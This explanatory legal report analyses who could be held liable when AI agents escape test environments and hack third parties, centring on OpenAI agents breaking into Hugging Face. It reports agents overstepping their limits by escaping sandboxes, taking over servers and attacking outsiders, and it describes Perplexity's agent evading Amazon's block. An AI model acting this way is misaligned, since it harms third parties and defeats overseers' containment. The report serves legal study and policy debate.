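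In Congress, Representative Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on October 7, 2026, according to Targeted News Service. The act would make developers liable to third parties for harm their agents cause, even if the developers took reasonable care. A bill from Senators Hawley and Chris Murphy is closer to negligence. Stanciuc describes it as making developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities.

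The SAFE AI Act, another discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The 2026 break-ins fit that description closely, since nobody at the companies intended them. But a court might have to decide whether Hugging Face was a third party, because OpenAI was its customer. The victims would also need a law that covers purely financial losses. Developers will want a defense for cases where the user ordered the wrongdoing or removed the safeguards.

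The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has written a model bill for legislatures to adopt. The institute's *Strict liability model bill one pager* (2026) proposes strict liability for frontier developers. Victims could sue, including through class actions, within six years of discovering an injury, and attorneys general could seek civil penalties. Developers could not use contracts to force victims into arbitration or to make other companies cover their liability. Existing claims such as negligence would remain available.

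## Computer-intrusion laws and the problem of intent

If a person had broken into Hugging Face the way OpenAI's agents did, a federal prosecutor could charge them under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American law against hacking. Victims can also sue under the CFAA and recover the cost of investigating a break-in and repairing the damage, which negligence law often does not allow. But Congress wrote the law for people who break into computers deliberately, and there is no evidence that any human at OpenAI wanted the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems.

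### What the CFAA prohibits

The most general offense, in section 1030(a)(2), is to intentionally access a computer without authorization and obtain information from it. The statute covers nearly every computer on the internet, and the intruder does not have to damage anything.

Section 1030(a)(5) adds three offenses that involve damage, which the CFAA defines as impairing the integrity or availability of data, a program or a system.

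| Offense | What the defendant must do | Mental state for the damage | Usual maximum for a first offense if losses reach $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a)(5)(A) | Knowingly cause the transmission of a program, code or command | Intent | 10 years |
| (a)(5)(B) | Intentionally access a computer without authorization | Recklessness | 5 years |
| (a)(5)(C) | Intentionally access a computer without authorization | None, but there must be financial loss as well as damage | 1 year |

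Misusing a system one is allowed to enter is usually not an offense under (a)(2). In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant took money to look up a license plate in a database he could use for his work. The Supreme Court held that he had not violated the CFAA, because he was entitled to enter that part of the system, whatever his reasons. The false tip to the Philadelphia police is probably outside the CFAA too, since the model used a form open to the public. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used stolen credentials and software flaws, so they clearly had no authorization, and the difficult question in their case is intent.

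### Where the case against a developer fails

Most elements of a section 1030(a)(2) case would be easy to prove. The agents entered Hugging Face's computers without its authorization and obtained information. The case fails because the statute requires that the access be made "intentionally", and a prosecutor would have to show that a person intended it. OpenAI's staff deliberately ran a test, but they intended the agents to stay inside it.

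The offense originally applied to anyone who "knowingly" accessed a computer without authorization. In 1986 Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally", and the Senate committee responsible explained that it wanted to exclude mistaken, inadvertent and careless access. OpenAI's critics mostly accuse it of carelessness, which the change was meant to exclude.

The recklessness offense, (a)(5)(B), looks more promising, but it still requires intentional access. Recklessness describes only how the defendant caused the damage. Someone who breaks into a hospital's computer out of curiosity and crashes it may be guilty. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) argue in *AI Gone Rogue*, a legal alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr, that a company could be liable under (a)(5)(B) if it deliberately disables safeguards and runs a highly capable hacking model with some connection to outside networks.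 A court could well call that reckless, but on the ordinary reading, a company that recklessly lets an agent break in has not intentionally accessed anything.

The offense in (a)(5)(A) does not require access, but it does require knowledge and intent. Nobody at OpenAI "knowingly" caused the agents to send malicious commands to Hugging Face or "intentionally" caused damage.

In Anthropic's tests, staff did want Claude to break into a target, but in one incident Claude attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. A prosecutor could argue that this access was intentional and that Anthropic was only wrong about whose computer it was. However, Anthropic believed the target was a simulation it had the right to attack. Courts generally require the defendant to know that the access was unauthorized, so an honest mistake is a good defense even if it was careless.

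The same gap appears in other federal crimes. Peterson and Nolette imagine a trading agent that wrongly concludes that spoofing (misleading the market with orders it plans to cancel) is legal, and does it on a large scale. No human knowingly took part in the spoofing. At worst, someone negligently failed to catch the agent's error, and negligence isn't enough for a conviction.

According to Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026), most commentators doubt that OpenAI or Anthropic violated the CFAA, largely because no human decided to break in. The article also quotes TechCrunch's suggestion that prosecutors would have an easier case if the agents had attacked critical infrastructure, and might be more eager to charge a Chinese developer. Neither circumstance would show that a human intended the break-in, though either might make prosecutors more willing to bring a case.

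Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, directs the attorney general to prioritize CFAA enforcement against anyone who uses AI to illegally access or damage a computer. The order can affect which cases prosecutors choose, but only Congress can change what they have to prove about intent.

Cohen and colleagues advise companies that weaken safeguards for a test to record their risk assessment, the containment they relied on and who approved the decision. They think such a record can be an effective defense against an accusation of recklessness. It could also hurt the company, because a record that describes the danger proves that someone was conscious of the risk. The record will help only if the precautions it describes were reasonable and the company took them.

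### Programs that exceed their authors' plans

The best precedent for prosecuting a developer is *United States v. Morris* (1991). In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that spread by itself from computer to computer, partly by guessing passwords. He meant it to spread unnoticed and show that security was weak. To stop it from copying itself endlessly onto the same machine, he programmed it to check whether a copy was already running. Administrators could have blocked it by making their computers always report a copy, so he programmed it to ignore that report one time in seven. That was far too often, and computers at universities and military sites around the country slowed down or crashed.

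Morris argued that he had not intended any damage. The appeals court upheld his conviction because the statute at the time required prosecutors to prove only that he intended the unauthorized access. He received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

*Morris* shows that a program's author can be legally responsible for what it does on its own. Morris did not choose each computer the program entered, and he had lost control of it by the time the damage became serious. A claimant against OpenAI could therefore argue that the company can be liable even if it did not choose Hugging Face as a target or foresee how the attack would unfold.

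But Morris designed his program to enter other people's computers. OpenAI told its agents to exploit one specified flaw in a piece of software in a test environment. *Morris* would fit much better if a developer released an agent onto the internet with instructions to break into whatever it could find, and the agent then did more harm than the developer wanted.

*Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021) has the same limitation. A car owner sued after Porsche sent his vehicle a remote software update that unintentionally caused damage. A federal court in Georgia found that he had adequately alleged the intent the CFAA requires. The court had to assume his allegations were true, so the ruling shows little about what he could have proved. More importantly, Porsche meant to reach the car's system when it sent the update.

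Cohen and colleagues cite both cases to argue that a company can be liable whether people blame the break-ins on a rogue AI or on human hubris. The cases do make it hard for a developer to argue in its defense that it didn't intend the damage. But neither case held anyone liable for access that no human intended.

### Restarting a test after warnings

A prosecutor could reply that OpenAI knew what would happen when it restarted its tests on July 7, because by then its staff had seen agents reach the internet and take over a server. Courts sometimes treat a person who is practically certain that an act will cause a result as intending that result. For example, someone who blows up a plane to collect insurance on the cargo intends to kill the passengers, even if he would be glad if they survived.

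OpenAI's staff probably weren't practically certain that the agents would break in. They had just repaired the server, so they could honestly have expected the agents to stay inside. They might also have suspected another escape without expecting a break-in, since an agent can reach the internet and only read web pages. Running hacking agents without the usual safeguards is better evidence of recklessness than of practical certainty, and the CFAA requires more than recklessness for the access.

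The argument would become much stronger if a company discovered that its agents were inside a stranger's servers and left them running, because it would then be knowingly choosing to let the access continue. Internal messages from OpenAI could therefore matter a great deal, especially if they show that anyone knew about attacks on outsiders earlier than the company has said.

### *Amazon v. Perplexity*: who does the accessing

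In early August 2026, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, considered whether an AI agent or a person is accessing a website when the agent visits it. The case, *Amazon v. Perplexity*, concerns an AI browser made by the company Perplexity. A user can tell the browser's agent to buy toilet paper, for example, and the agent visits Amazon and buys it.

Amazon told Perplexity that its agent was not allowed on the site and tried to block it. According to Techdirt, Perplexity got around the block by leaving out the label that would have identified its software. Amazon sued under the CFAA, and a district court granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that kept Perplexity's tools off Amazon while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit rejected the injunction, holding that it is a person, rather than the agent, who accesses the site under the CFAA.

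It is harder to say which person is responsible, because Perplexity built the agent and got it past the block, but the user told it to go to Amazon. The ruling concerned a preliminary injunction, so it is not a final decision on whether Perplexity broke the law.

The ruling could help victims of the 2026 break-ins because it makes it difficult for a developer to argue that the agent accessed the computer and no person did. In OpenAI's tests, there was also no separate user to blame. But the ruling probably also hurts the victims, because if the agents did not do the accessing, their awareness that the attack was unethical cannot easily count as the intent the CFAA requires. A court would have to look for that intent in a human, and the humans did not know about the attack.

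Intent is much easier to establish in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, since both the user and Perplexity wanted the agent to reach Amazon. The outcome of disputes like this will probably depend on whether the agent had permission. Whether a website can ban a customer's shopping agent matters commercially, but the answer will not help a company that an agent unexpectedly attacked.

### The victim's own lawsuit

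Section 1030(g) allows anyone who suffers damage or loss because of a CFAA violation to sue the violator for compensation and an injunction. They must sue within two years of the act or of discovering the damage. The violation must also involve one of five listed consequences. For most businesses, the relevant one is a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. The others are physical injury, interference with medical care, a threat to public health or safety, and damage to certain government computers.

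Hugging Face could easily show $5,000 in losses. The CFAA counts the reasonable cost of responding to a break-in, assessing the damage and restoring systems, along with revenue lost to an interruption in service. These are largely the same financial losses that make a negligence claim difficult. The Modal customer whose system the agents used as a base could also claim its response costs, and the accounting firm's supplier could claim the cost of restoring its records.

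All of them would still have to prove a violation, including the same mental state that a criminal case requires. Cohen and colleagues suggest that victims could sue based on recklessness or foreseeability. Those theories might establish responsibility for the damage, but victims would still have to prove that the access was intentional.

Section 1030(g) also bars claims under the CFAA for the negligent design or manufacture of hardware, software or firmware. If the supplier argued that the developer had trained the accounting agent badly, the developer would reply that Congress excluded this kind of claim. The bar applies less clearly when a company carelessly operates a test, as OpenAI allegedly did, because running software is different from designing it. The bar also does not affect claims under state law, so the supplier could still sue for negligence or over a defective product.

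### California's broader hacking law

Hugging Face's best chance under an existing hacking law is probably in California. Section 502 of the state's Penal Code, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, applies to anyone who "knowingly and without permission accesses or causes to be accessed" a computer. Unlike the CFAA, it covers a company that causes access, so a court does not have to decide whether OpenAI or its agents entered Hugging Face's servers. It also requires knowledge, which can be easier to prove than the intent the CFAA requires.

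According to Just Security, most criminal statutes that use the word "knowingly" require the defendant to know the facts that make the conduct criminal, but not to know that the conduct is illegal. OpenAI therefore could not defend itself by claiming that it misunderstood the law. The claimant would still need to show that someone at the company knew the agents were getting into computers without permission.

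Owners and lessees of the affected computers and data have three years to sue under section 502 for any damage or loss, even if it is less than $5,000. Hugging Face has not sued, but a nonprofit has used the statute indirectly.

### *LASST v. OpenAI*

On September 29, 2026, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, sued OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation in San Francisco Superior Court. The law firm Gerstein Harrow and LASST's own lawyers are representing the nonprofit. The case appears to be the first public lawsuit seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm caused by its rogue systems, according to a CNBC report cited in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026).

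LASST alleges that OpenAI broke section 502 by accessing Hugging Face's systems or causing its agents to access them, taking or using data, and introducing a "computer contaminant", the statute's term for malicious code. But LASST does not own those systems, so it cannot sue under section 502. It has instead sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful and unfair business practices. A claimant can use the ban on unlawful practices to enforce another statute, even one that does not let that claimant sue directly.

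The complaint blames OpenAI for disabling safeguards and giving agents tasks they could not solve as intended. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* describes the central allegation as a failure to rein in hundreds of agents that OpenAI knew were out of control. Proving that knowledge will be hard. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that LASST alleges the agents themselves "knowingly" entered Hugging Face's systems, and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused this "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness".

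The agents' own reasoning supports the first allegation well, but a court would have to accept that software can know something in the legal sense and that its knowledge counts as OpenAI's. The second allegation relies on a more familiar idea, willful blindness. Under a 2011 Supreme Court decision, people are willfully blind if they believe there is a high probability that something is true and deliberately avoid confirming it. The usual example is a smuggler who suspects that a suitcase contains drugs and takes care not to open it.

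OpenAI's staff do not obviously fit that description, because they investigated alerts in June and July, even though by OpenAI's account they misunderstood what they found. The advice in June not to stop the test could look worse if messages show that someone wanted to avoid learning more. LASST may get any such messages if the case reaches discovery.

The complaint also cites section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, which bars defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy. But section 502 still requires that a defendant acted "knowingly", and OpenAI can deny knowledge without mentioning autonomy.

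LASST's claim of an unfair practice may avoid the problem of intent, because it does not depend on a violation of section 502. LASST argues that OpenAI makes outsiders bear the consequences of its unsafe decisions. It cites a letter in which OpenAI and other technology leaders urged organizations to make cyber defense an immediate priority. California courts have used several tests of unfairness, so the outcome of this claim is harder to predict. A judge might sympathize with LASST's argument about outsiders but be reluctant to use such a general law to decide how a company should test AI.

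### How a nonprofit can sue over someone else's servers

To sue under the Unfair Competition Law, a private claimant must have lost money or property because of the unfair practice. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that LASST bases its standing on "dozens of hours" that its staff diverted from other work to give three briefings about the incident to regulators, civil society and the public.

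This argument has some support in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), in which a doctors' association had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy on referrals to out-of-network doctors. The California Supreme Court held that an organization can have standing if it diverts resources to counter a threat to its existing mission, as long as it does not spend them on the lawsuit itself. OpenAI could respond that LASST exists to work on dangerous technology, so briefing people about a dangerous incident was its normal work. The association also had members whom the insurer's policy affected directly, whereas OpenAI's agents did nothing to LASST.

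Hugging Face would not have this problem. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told WIRED that his group went ahead because Hugging Face, "the obvious potential plaintiff", was not taking action, for what he called structural reasons. He may have meant its business relationships, since OpenAI is a customer and Hugging Face's platform depends on companies that build AI. Hugging Face may also prefer to wait for the state investigations to uncover more evidence, since it has until at least July 2028 to sue.

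### The injunction LASST wants

LASST is asking for an injunction forbidding OpenAI to knowingly access computers without authorization or cause anyone else's computers to be accessed, including through agents it develops, deploys, modifies or uses. It also wants the court to prohibit unlawful or unfair business practices more generally and to award attorneys' fees. It is not asking for damages, which private claimants cannot recover under the Unfair Competition Law.

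LASST must show that OpenAI is likely to repeat its conduct. The complaint cites later disclosures of other incidents involving OpenAI's agents, including a May attack on RubyGems, a site that distributes software packages, and intrusions involving Australian government websites. These help show that the Hugging Face incident was not isolated. OpenAI will presumably point to the safeguards it has added since.

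Even a complete victory might change less than LASST hopes. The main part of the injunction would forbid only knowing access, which California law already forbids. If OpenAI's agents escaped again without anyone's knowledge, OpenAI could argue that it had not violated the order. Courts also dislike injunctions that only require a defendant to obey the law, because such orders give little guidance on what the defendant must do. An order to keep certain tests off any network connected to the internet would be easier to enforce. But a company under an injunction can face penalties for contempt of court, and OpenAI would find it much harder to claim ignorance after a second attack. Whitmer told Axios that he hopes an injunction would lead the whole industry to change how it develops AI.

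OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, called the Hugging Face incident serious but the lawsuit "completely without merit". The court appears not to have published any ruling in the case yet, even on whether LASST has standing.

### The English Computer Misuse Act

English law reaches much the same result. Under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offense by causing a computer to perform a function with intent to secure access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorized. As in *Morris*, the intent does not have to concern a particular computer. Section 3 covers doing an unauthorized act that impairs a computer, or causing someone or something else to do it, and recklessness about the impairment is enough. But the defendant must know that the act is unauthorized, so a developer that carelessly let an agent escape would probably not be guilty under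 either section. The Act does not give victims a right to sue.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want to amend the CFAA to cover careless developers. They announced their AI Agent Accountability Act on October 1, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes the bill as already introduced, while *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* (LaCasse) refers only to plans to introduce it.

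The bill treats operators, who run agents, differently from developers. 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a Taiwanese news report, gives these conditions for criminal and civil liability:

- An operator is liable if it knows that its agent will recklessly cause damage or loss through hacking.
- A developer is liable if it knew or should have known that its agent was able to hack and it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

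The operator's standard oddly mixes knowledge and recklessness. If a court read it literally, the accounting firm would not be liable, because it did not know that its agent would attack a supplier. Roll Call instead describes the bill as making users liable for "reckless deployment", which would cover a firm that saw the danger and ignored it. The verdict could therefore depend on which wording becomes law.

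The standard for developers is much stricter. Most capable coding models can find and exploit software flaws, so developers will rarely be able to deny that they should have known. The case would depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable, which is essentially a negligence test. Roll Call's description, "reckless design", suggests that prosecutors would have to prove more than negligence.

OpenAI would have difficulty defending itself under either version of the developer's standard. It deliberately built an agent that could hack, and its own later experiments suggest that safeguards it left out would have greatly reduced the danger. It could still argue that isolation was a reasonable safeguard for a test of this kind. But the new criminal penalties could not apply to the July attack, because the Constitution bars Congress from punishing conduct that was not a crime when it occurred.

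The bill would also need to address the CFAA's existing bar on suits over negligently designed software. A claim that a developer left out reasonable safeguards closely resembles a claim of negligent design, so developers would argue that the bar still applied unless Congress clearly removed it. The standard also raises a problem for developers who publish a model's weights, since anyone who downloads the model can remove its safeguards. If safeguards counted as reasonable only when downloaders could not remove them, few developers could publish a capable model without risking liability.

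The proposed civil liability is easier to justify than the criminal liability. It seems fair for a developer to pay for an intrusion that reasonable precautions would have prevented. Imprisoning an engineer for the same mistake is a much bigger step, because criminal law usually requires at least a gross failure of care. Murphy has nonetheless said executives could face prison. The bill would let state attorneys general, as well as the US attorney general, bring cases, so companies could not rely on federal reluctance to prosecute.

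### The Senate hearing

On September 30, the day before the announcement, Hawley chaired a Senate subcommittee hearing on attacks by AI agents. He compared agents to other products and argued that an agent's makers should be responsible if reckless design lets it crash a hospital's emergency room or shut down a bank. He said he had invited Sam Altman, who declined to attend. OpenAI said it had received the invitation only the previous Friday.

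Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, thought there was a place for criminal law, but warned that hacking statutes could be limited because they require proof of intent, a standard written for human wrongdoers. He saw more immediate potential in state tort law, which he considered flexible enough for new situations, and in the FTC's power over unfair and deceptive practices. He also observed that no law requires AI companies to report when someone hacks their most advanced models or a hostile group uses them.

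Intent would be much less of an obstacle in a case described by another witness, Kurt Gaudette of the cybersecurity company Dragos. He told senators that an AI model had guided an attacker into the control network of a water facility and attempted more than 2,800 attacks using login credentials. Because the human attacker wanted to break in, prosecutors could treat the model as a tool.

Some other recommendations would make it easier to find out what an agent did. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of the AI safety company Apollo Research, asked Congress to require developers to preserve agents' written reasoning. He warned that within 12 months models might develop a language that people cannot understand. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now runs the AI Futures Project, wanted developers to disclose incident logs to outsiders. These measures could show when a company learned that its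 agents had escaped, but they would not help a victim if nobody knew.

Ohm suggested adding a right to sue developers and deployers under the CFAA when an agent commits a cyberattack. Victims can already sue under section 1030(g), so the new right would be useful mainly if it did not require a human to have intended the access. He also recommended strict liability for developers and deployers, but only when an AI-related cyber incident causes serious physical injury or death, so Hugging Face would still need the new right to recover its costs.

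## Criminal responsibility of individuals for failing to contain an agent

Hacking laws mostly punish people who mean to break in, but other criminal laws punish people who take serious risks with someone else's life, even if they hope nothing will go wrong. An engineer or manager could therefore be prosecuted over agent behavior that they didn't want, although most of these laws apply only if someone is killed, injured or at least endangered.

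Suppose an engineer is testing an agent that her company built for hacking. In May it escapes its test environment, and she finds that it only read some web pages. She closes the gap it used and restarts the test in July. The agent escapes by a different route and attacks a hospital. The hospital's systems crash, and a patient on a ventilator dies.

### Using an agent as an instrument

Someone who commits a crime through an unwitting helper is as guilty as if he had done it himself. Lawyers call the helper an innocent agent. In *R v Michael* (1840), a mother who wanted her baby dead gave a nurse laudanum and said it was medicine. The nurse left it on a mantelpiece, where her five-year-old son found it and gave it to the baby. An English jury convicted the mother of murder, even though the poison had not reached the baby as she had planned.

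Section 2.06 of the Model Penal Code has a similar rule for anyone who causes an innocent "person" to carry out the crime. The American Law Institute defined "person" to cover human beings and, where relevant, corporations, so an AI agent does not qualify. The gap hardly matters, though. Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, argues that an AI system is literally an instrument, and would treat the human who uses it as having committed the crime directly. Hörnle, in *The Challenges of Human–Robot Interaction for Substantive Criminal Law*, likewise sees no difference between a gun and a tool with some intelligence, at least for crimes defined by their result, such as killing.

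An accountant who tells an AI agent to wipe a rival's server is guilty of the same crime as if he had wiped it himself. He is probably still guilty if the agent wipes the wrong company's server, because under section 2.03 of the Model Penal Code it generally doesn't matter that the harm fell on a different company's property than he intended.

Under the doctrine of innocent agency, a court can treat the AI agent's conduct as the engineer's. The prosecutor must still prove that she had the mental state required for the crime, and she did not intend to attack anyone.

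### Helping with someone else's crime

A person who fails to contain an AI agent cannot be its accomplice. Aiding a crime requires that somebody commit one, and as Coco notes, a machine that cannot form a guilty mind does not commit a crime.

A developer's employee could be an accomplice if a human customer used the agent to commit a crime. In the United States, according to Just Security, the helper must usually act with the purpose of seeing the crime succeed, and knowing about it is not enough. Two cases against companies and their officers suggest what kind of help shows that purpose. Prosecutors charged FedEx with conspiring to distribute drugs because it kept shipping for illegal online pharmacies despite repeated official warnings, but they dropped the case four days into the trial. FedEx had treated the pharmacies much like any other customer. Staff at the classified-ads site Backpage,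 by contrast, edited prostitution ads and coached advertisers on how to get them past moderation. Several Backpage officers pleaded guilty or were convicted, under a law that requires a similar intent.

An engineer whose company sells the same agent to everyone, including some fraudsters, is in a position much closer to FedEx's, but hers is closer to Backpage's if she helps a customer reword a request so that the agent will write phishing emails.

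### Reckless endangerment

The Model Penal Code makes it a crime to recklessly do something that may put another person in danger of death or serious injury. Nobody has to be hurt, so the engineer could be guilty even if the patient survived. The official commentary in the Hawaii Revised Statutes says this general offense removed the need for a separate law on each dangerous instrument or act. So in principle it already covers AI agents. The New Jersey Statutes' *Endangering another person* (2026) goes further and covers a substantial risk of any bodily injury.

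To show recklessness, the prosecutor would have to prove that the engineer knew of the danger and ran an unjustifiable risk. The escape in May shows she knew the agent could get out, but not that she knew it might endanger anyone's life, since the agent had only read web pages. If it had crashed a clinic's booking system in May, the case against her would be far stronger.

Her repair also counts in her favor, because someone who fixes the flaw she knows about may honestly think she has dealt with the danger. It would count for less if she had noticed that the agent kept looking for new ways out. Even a worthwhile test would not justify the risk if she could have run it on machines with no outside connection.

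None of this helps much with the break-ins of 2026, because there is no public evidence that they put anyone's life in danger.

### Manslaughter

If the patient dies, the most likely charges are manslaughter and negligent homicide. Under the Model Penal Code, a person who recklessly causes a death is guilty of manslaughter. *Attempt, Reckless Homicide, and Design* (2007) lists many state laws that use the same definition of recklessness. Negligent homicide is a lesser crime that requires only criminal negligence.

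*People v. Knoller*, a California case, shows how earlier incidents can prove awareness of danger. Marjorie Knoller and her husband kept two very large dogs in a San Francisco apartment building. According to Just Security, the dogs had been out of control or had threatened people and other dogs about 30 times, and Knoller knew she was not strong enough to hold them. She kept walking them unmuzzled until they killed a neighbor in the hallway. A jury convicted her of second-degree murder and her husband, who was not there during the attack, of involuntary manslaughter. The California Supreme Court held that second-degree murder requires awareness of endangering another person's life, and a judge later sentenced Knoller to 15 years to life.

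The husband's conviction suggests that people can be criminally responsible for what an agent does while they are asleep. But one harmless escape is much weaker evidence of danger than 30 frightening incidents, and the engineer had tried to prevent another escape.

In English law, a defendant can be guilty of gross negligence manslaughter without having noticed the danger. The prosecutor must prove that the defendant breached a duty of care to the victim, and that the breach carried a serious and obvious risk of death, caused the death, and was bad enough to be criminal. In *R v Rose* (2017), an optometrist failed to examine the back of a boy's eyes, where she would have seen signs of the condition that killed him five months later. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction, holding that the risk of death had to be obvious from what she knew at the time, not from what a proper examination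 would have told her.

An engineer who never read the agent's logs could use the same argument in England. An American jury might be less likely to accept it, since negligent homicide depends on what she should have noticed. Under either rule, there can still be what some criminal lawyers call a "negligence failure", in which an AI system does serious harm but no one is to blame under the usual tests of foreseeability, awareness and risk-taking. People who build or run such a system may know that something could go wrong without being able to say what.

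An earlier escape partly solves this problem by making a vague worry specific. There may still be nobody to convict, however, if the knowledge is spread among several people. The person who investigated the escape in May might have known what the agent could do, while the colleague who restarted the agent in July knew only that someone had repaired a server. A court generally cannot convict one person by adding together what several colleagues knew.

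### Failing to stop an agent

Suppose the engineer gets an alert at night that the agent is inside the hospital's network, and she goes back to bed. Her wrong is a failure to act, so the prosecutor must show that she had a legal duty to act. The treatise chapter *Omissions* explains that bystanders mostly have no such duty, even if they could prevent the harm at no risk to themselves. Under section 2.01 of the Model Penal Code, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Actus Reus*, the duty can come from a law other than the one that defines the crime.

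She probably has such a duty for either of two reasons, the first being her job. In *R v Pittwood* (1902), a gatekeeper at an English railway crossing went to lunch and left the gate open, and a train killed a man crossing in a cart. The court held that the gatekeeper's contract with the railway company could also support a duty to the public, and that he was guilty of manslaughter. An on-call engineer has a somewhat similar job.

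The other reason is that she started the test. In *R v Miller* (1983), a squatter fell asleep with a lit cigarette, woke to find his mattress smoldering, and moved to another room. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson because he had created the danger, even if by accident, and then did nothing about it.

The prosecutor would have to prove a guilty mind as well as the duty. She was at least reckless if she saw the alert and understood it, but may only have been careless if she misread it as a false alarm. The prosecutor would also have to show that stopping the agent at two would have saved the patient. Sachoulidou (2024), in *AI Systems and Criminal Liability*, accepts that a supervisor with a legal duty to intervene can be criminally negligent, but warns that this holds only if the supervisor has real control over what happens next. The supervisor here would have very little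 control over an agent that takes over a network in ninety seconds.

### A commander who has seen earlier errors

International criminal law usually requires more than carelessness. Coco imagines a general who knows that an autonomous weapon has mistaken civilians for combatants but still sends it into a city, where it destroys a school. The case closely resembles deploying an agent with a known history of escapes.

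The International Criminal Court usually requires intent and knowledge. The general must mean to cause the deaths or know that they will happen in the ordinary course of events, and the court has demanded a high degree of certainty. A few earlier mistakes show only a risk, which probably isn't enough. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness for the crime of attacking civilians, so the general could be guilty under its approach. Negligence is usually not enough for a war crime.

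Commanders can also be responsible for crimes that they should have known their subordinates were committing. But a weapon is not a subordinate, and it cannot commit a crime. Coco therefore considers another reading of this rule, in which a commander's failure to act is a separate offense of neglecting a duty. That would come close to a crime of failing to contain a machine, though Coco thinks the law would have to develop considerably first.

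### Crimes of failing to contain particular dangers

Neither the Model Penal Code nor federal law contains a general crime of negligently letting an agent act outside the limits set for it. Legislatures have created crimes like this for particular dangers, and some require much less fault than recklessness.

*Section 399* of the California Penal Code (2024) applies to the keeper of a "mischievous animal" who knows its propensities and keeps it without ordinary care. The offense is a felony if the animal kills someone who had taken reasonable precautions, and can be a misdemeanor or a felony if it seriously injures such a person. These elements of known tendencies and ordinary carelessness would suit the engineer's case very well, but an agent is not an animal, and courts do not extend criminal statutes by analogy. In *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), the Supreme Court held that a law against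 transporting stolen motor vehicles did not cover an airplane, because people deserve fair warning of what is criminal.

A person can be convicted under the federal Clean Water Act even without knowing of an earlier problem. In the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Hanousek* (1999), the defendant supervised a rock-quarrying project beside an Alaskan railroad, where an oil pipeline ran within a few feet of the tracks. Before he took over, a contractor had covered about 300 feet of the pipeline to protect it. After Hanousek took over, the only further protection was a movable platform for the digging machine. The machine's operator drove off the platform to clear some rocks and hit the pipe, spilling between 1,000 and 5,000 gallons of oil into a river. Hanousek was sentenced to six months in prison, six months in a halfway house and a $5,000 fine.

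The defendant argued that the jury could convict him only if it found gross negligence. The court disagreed because the statute says only "negligently", and held that Congress may punish ordinary carelessness by people who handle things that endanger the public. He was convicted for his own failure to protect the pipe, not for the operator's mistake. The Tenth Circuit (2005) also read the statute to cover ordinary negligence, and held that a defendant need not know that the pollutant will end up in protected water.

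This law could already apply when an AI agent causes a spill. If a fuel depot's manager carelessly lets an agent control the valves and it empties a tank into a river, the manager has arguably caused the spill through his own negligence, even though software opened the valve. But the law protects only water, so it would not cover a data leak.

The Pennsylvania Consolidated Statutes (2017) closely follow section 220.2 of the Model Penal Code, which deals with catastrophes. They punish anyone who at least recklessly causes a catastrophe through explosion, flood, poison gas or similar forces, or "by any other means of causing potentially widespread injury or damage". Recklessly creating the risk of a catastrophe is a separate felony. A third offense is knowingly or recklessly failing to take reasonable measures against a catastrophe. It applies to people who have a legal duty to act, or who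 did or agreed to the act that caused the danger.

Other states have changed the formula in ways that matter a good deal for agents:

| Law | Mental state | Harm required | Could it cover an AI agent as written? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, dangerous animals | Knows the animal's tendencies and fails to take ordinary care | Death or serious injury | No |
| Clean Water Act | Ordinary negligence | A pollutant reaches protected water | Yes, if the agent causes the spill |
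| Pennsylvania, risking a catastrophe | Recklessness | Only a risk of catastrophe | Possibly, if software counts as "dangerous means" |
| New Jersey, failing to prevent widespread harm | Knowledge or recklessness | Actual or threatened serious injury to five people, or damage to homes or a large building | Possibly, if the harm is physical |
| Hawaii, failing to control dangerous means | Knows of the danger and responds negligently | Danger to life or property | Possibly, once the defendant knows of the danger |
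| North Dakota, risking a catastrophe | Recklessness | Only a risk, which can be of property loss above $500,000 | Possibly, even without physical harm |

The New Jersey Revised Statutes (2024) would not cover a break-in that only cost a company money. Hawaii law comes closer to covering negligent containment. The Hawaii Revised Statutes' *Failure to control widely dangerous means* makes it a misdemeanor to respond negligently to a known danger from something the defendant used. The Hawaii Legislature's *Act 181* (2006) defines widely dangerous means to include any force or means that could cause widespread injury or damage. The engineer who ignored the alert might be guilty of this offense. She would not be guilty merely for restarting the test, because she didn't yet know that the agent was endangering anyone.

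The broadest wording is in the North Dakota Century Code's *Release of destructive forces*, which covers catastrophes caused "by any means". The code uses "willfully", which in North Dakota includes recklessness. Read literally, it could make it a felony to recklessly risk an agent causing half a million dollars of property loss, even if the loss never happens. The accounting firm's supplier lost $400,000, which is just below that threshold.

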